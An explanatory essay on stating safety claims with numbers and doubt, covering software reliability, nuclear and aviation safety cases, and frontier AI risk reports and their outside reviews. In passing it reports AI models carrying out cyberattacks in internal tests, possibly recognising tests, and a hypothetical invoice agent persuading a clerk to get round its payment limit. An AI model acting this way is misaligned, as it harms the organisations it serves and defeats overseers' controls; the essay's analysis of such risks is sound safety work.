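Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety at the University of Bielefeld, is sceptical about claims of tiny failure rates, but not about all numerical claims. The best results he knew of, collected in *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), included a smart-card system of 100,000 lines that one company had delivered with 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines, or about four in all. Ladkin argued that developers who expect even a few faults cannot start out confident that their program fails less than once in a million hours, and that no feasible test will give them that confidence. He advised engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

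Ten years later he and Littlewood explained when a more modest claim is justified. They describe a client who wants to reuse an operating system because its logs show 100 million hours without a failure in one function. The logs support the claim only if any failure would have been noticed and future inputs will follow exactly the same pattern as past ones, which the client could hardly show. Unknown dependencies can also make a record misleading. In one assessment, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not use GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

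The two camps agree that a clean record can mislead and that testing before use cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect think requiring a number wastes resources and tempts people to fool themselves. But those engineers also want better development practices, and "better" has to mean that fewer systems fail dangerously, which is a claim about frequency. Littlewood and Strigini count it as a benefit of calculation that it can show when there are only weak grounds for confidence in a system. This is a good reason to state a number, provided that engineers also state their doubt about it.

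### What 1 per cent of doubt does

Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 demand in a million. Bishop and colleagues worked out how likely she should think it, at worst, that the system fails on the next demand. If her claim is true, the chance is at most 1 in a million. If it is false, she has not said how bad the system might be, so in the worst case it fails every time. Let *y* be the limit she claims and *x* her doubt about it:

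P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With *x* at 0.01 and *y* at 0.000001, the answer is almost exactly 0.01, which is 10,000 times the limit she claimed. Claiming a stricter limit would barely lower it if she remained 99 per cent confident, because nearly all the risk comes from the 1 per cent chance that she is wrong.

Engineers sometimes try to deal with doubt by claiming less than they believe. Bishop and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. People were reasonably confident that its protection software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so they would claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. By the formula, this is safe only if they are more than 99.9 per cent confident of the 1 in 10,000 figure.

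It is usually too pessimistic to assume that the system always fails if the claim is wrong, since a few hours of testing would rule that out. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) lets the engineer add a fallback, which is a limit on how often the system fails that she is sure of even if her main claim is false. The table shows how much difference the fallback makes.

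| Main claim: fails on fewer than | Confidence | Fallback limit | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in a million | 99% | None | 1 in 100 |
| 1 demand in a billion | 99% | None | 1 in 100 |
| 1 demand in a million | 99.9% | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 demand in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the same calculation for flawed scientific arguments. For a new system, engineers may gain more by improving a modest fallback than by making the main claim ten times stronger.

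The worst-case chance of failure falls as a system operates safely. If engineers are 80 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, and have no fallback, that chance starts at about 1 in 5. After 1,000 demands without an accident, it is about 1 in 10,000, because a system that failed often would probably have failed by then. A regulator can limit the harm in the meantime by allowing only a few copies into service. Each time an AI developer replaces its model, which may be every few months, the worst-case chance rises back towards its starting value.

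British safety law expects companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. In the 1990s, members of a study group on safety software in nuclear plants suggested a companion rule, "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted it by 2011.

### Building and attacking a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and continue until they can support each one directly. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that it cannot pay out more than £20,000 a day. That follows from three smaller claims:

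- Software outside the AI model adds up the day's payments and blocks any that would exceed the limit. The evidence is a proof or a set of tests.
- The agent has no other way to move money. The evidence is a list of its passwords and permissions.
- Nobody can raise the limit without a manager's approval. The evidence is the company's access records.

A critic can attack such a case by showing that some evidence is false, for instance because the list of permissions is out of date. The critic can also show that true evidence fails to support its claim, as when the company tested the blocking software only on payments in pounds and the agent also pays in euros. Or the critic may find a possibility nobody had considered, such as the agent persuading a clerk to make the payment for it.

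At Sizewell B, such criticism led engineers to make a weaker claim about the plant's main protection software. The safety case originally needed the software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The engineers reviewed the whole case and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

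A safety case that nobody seriously challenges can be worse than useless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had missed the danger and left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. People had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

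Touzet and colleagues raise a related objection to safety cases for AI. The purpose of a safety case is to support a claim, which is different from searching for every way harm could happen. They want developers to build risk models first and use the results as evidence in the case.

### A margin for what nobody has found

Engineers leave a margin in a bridge for loads they have not foreseen, and project managers keep reserves of money for the same reason. Benjamin and colleagues note that the Hubble Space Telescope cost more than three times its original estimate and the Space Shuttle programme more than four times. But NASA did not routinely ask for a similar margin when it compared a calculated risk with the highest risk it would accept. In its report for 2014, NASA's safety panel asked for a "healthy margin" between the two.

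Benjamin and colleagues explain how to set one. The accepted limit covers all risks, including the ones nobody has found, so the risk that engineers calculate has to be lower. If unmodelled risk is *k* times as large as the calculated risk, then:

highest acceptable calculated risk = accepted limit / (1 + k)

They suggest values of *k* based on the history of rockets and reactors. The last column applies them to a limit of 1 in 100.

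| Kind of project | k | Calculated risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| The same system has run at least 125 times and its risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | About 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule as important as safety | About 4 | 1 in 500 |
| New technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety behind cost or schedule | Up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

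A company racing to build ever larger AI models would belong near the bottom of the table. But the multiplier applies only to a risk calculated by a full PRA, which no AI developer has. The table also depends on managers answering frankly, and to choose the right margin they may have to write down that they put the schedule ahead of safety.

### What regulators ask of AI developers

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, and may do so in numbers or words. The code's examples range from a score such as "moderate" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

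The code lets developers choose their own criteria instead of setting an acceptable probability, but they must add a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. This description may be more useful than the estimate, because outsiders can check whether such a condition has arisen.

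Some researchers want regulators to set numerical limits. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and the regulator compares the results with a limit set in advance. Such limits exist in other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public.

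Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung were more cautious in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capabilities, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base decisions mainly on risk limits. They advised companies to use risk limits to decide which capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, are too dangerous, and then to test for those capabilities.

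Caution seems right for now. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an honest estimate of the risk runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the developer can decide whether the system passes by choosing which point in the range to report.

Setting a limit on acceptable risk can even lead people to cite a probability that nobody calculated. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. After interviewing the physicist Arthur Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, replied that there had never been such a probability, because the physicists had found that ignition was impossible. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless used the story as a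 model when he urged AI companies to calculate their chance of losing control of a very capable system.

### "Very low", "low" and 1.97

Leading developers mostly describe catastrophic risks in words. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as if it could. Google compares its models with "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below those levels, which provides a kind of safety margin.

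Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A third is that the company has considered enough ways for harm to happen, the claim reactor engineers have always found hardest to support. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

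Readers can interpret such words very differently. "Very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent in the reports of the UN's climate panel, but 5 to 20 per cent in those of American intelligence agencies. A reader of Anthropic's claims who takes "very unlikely" as 10 per cent and "somewhat likely" as 60 per cent would put the chance that a model has this fault and the safeguards would fail at 4 per cent. A reader who takes the words as 1 and 75 per cent would put it at 0.25 per cent, one-sixteenth as much.

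Verbal grades can still change when the evidence does. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised its February verdict on biological weapons after finding that filters it thought were blocking help with such weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

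Outsiders have criticised some of these arguments. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

The dispute over Anthropic's August report concerned a number. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the public version of the report that AI had sped up its work a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

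METR's staff also read the private version. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

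In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

So the August sentence may have been literally true, but it was a poor summary, because a reader would take "not yet" to mean the company was confident of being below the line. "Just under 2, and possibly above it already" would have been just as short. A threshold makes this mistake tempting because 1.97 and 2.03 are almost the same estimate, but only the second has consequences.

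Outside review has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. A separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and did not change the conclusions. Readers can see what METR concluded in each case, but they can't repeat most of its reasoning on acceleration.

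### Numbers, words and professional honesty

Requiring a number can lead people to produce one without the evidence to support it. Littlewood and Strigini found that targets were becoming stricter while methods for checking whether systems met them were not keeping up. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. For a later British reactor design, the figure was 1 in a billion. An engineer who must meet that target to get a licence has a strong reason to find an argument that the system meets it.

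Describing a risk in words avoids false precision, but it also makes the claim hard to prove wrong, as Murray and colleagues argued in their case for numbers. Developers should therefore give numbers for risks that people can count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a number mainly reflects what its author believes. It is still worth publishing, as a range and with reasons, because it lets readers see what the author meant by "very unlikely".

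Engineers' codes of ethics set a similar standard. Members of the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers, promise to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States tells its members to include all relevant information in their reports. By that standard, the August sentence should have mentioned that the factor might already exceed two. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code, which goes further, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves, or not deploy it. These codes bind individual members and not their employers, so they have little force when a company's lawyers or marketing staff write the final text.

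### Rewriting "the system is safe"

"The system is safe" gives a reader nothing to check. Suppose the company with the invoice agent has tested it on 6,000 past invoices, chosen at random, and staff found no wrong payments. The company also planted 200 errors among the payments, and the staff caught 190 of them. It could then make this claim:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Use | The agent pays invoices of up to £5,000 from suppliers on the approved list. |
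| Conditions | It uses the model version that the company tested, and separate software stops it from paying more than £20,000 a day. |
| Evidence | Staff found no wrong payments in a test of 6,000 invoices. They caught 95 per cent of planted errors. |
| Confidence | The company is about 85 per cent confident that the agent makes fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,900. |
| Known gaps | The company has not tested invoices written to deceive the agent, or invoices from suppliers' own AI agents. |
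| Monitoring | Staff check every payment within one working day. |
| Withdrawal | The company will withdraw this claim if the model changes, if the daily limit fails, or if staff find three wrong payments in a batch of 1,000. |

The limit of 1 in 1,900 comes from the rule of three, adjusted for the errors that staff miss: 3 / (0.95 × 6,000). The test alone would support this limit with 95 per cent confidence. But the company thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that future invoices will differ from past ones in some way that matters, which lowers the confidence to about 85 per cent (0.95 × 0.9). The company should state that the 1 in 10 figure is a judgement.

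Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, 15 per cent doubt leaves a worst-case chance of about 1 in 7 that the next payment is wrong. The company therefore needs the daily limit as well as the low error rate to protect its money. Three or more wrong payments in a batch of 1,000 trigger withdrawal because this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if the agent made 1 wrong payment in 1,900.

A developer can fill in the same table for a claim about catastrophes, but its confidence in the claim will rest almost entirely on judgement, so the other rows matter more. If Anthropic's February verdict on biological weapons had named working filters as a condition, and staff had checked every day that the filters were on, the company might have had to withdraw the verdict within a day of a filter shutting off.
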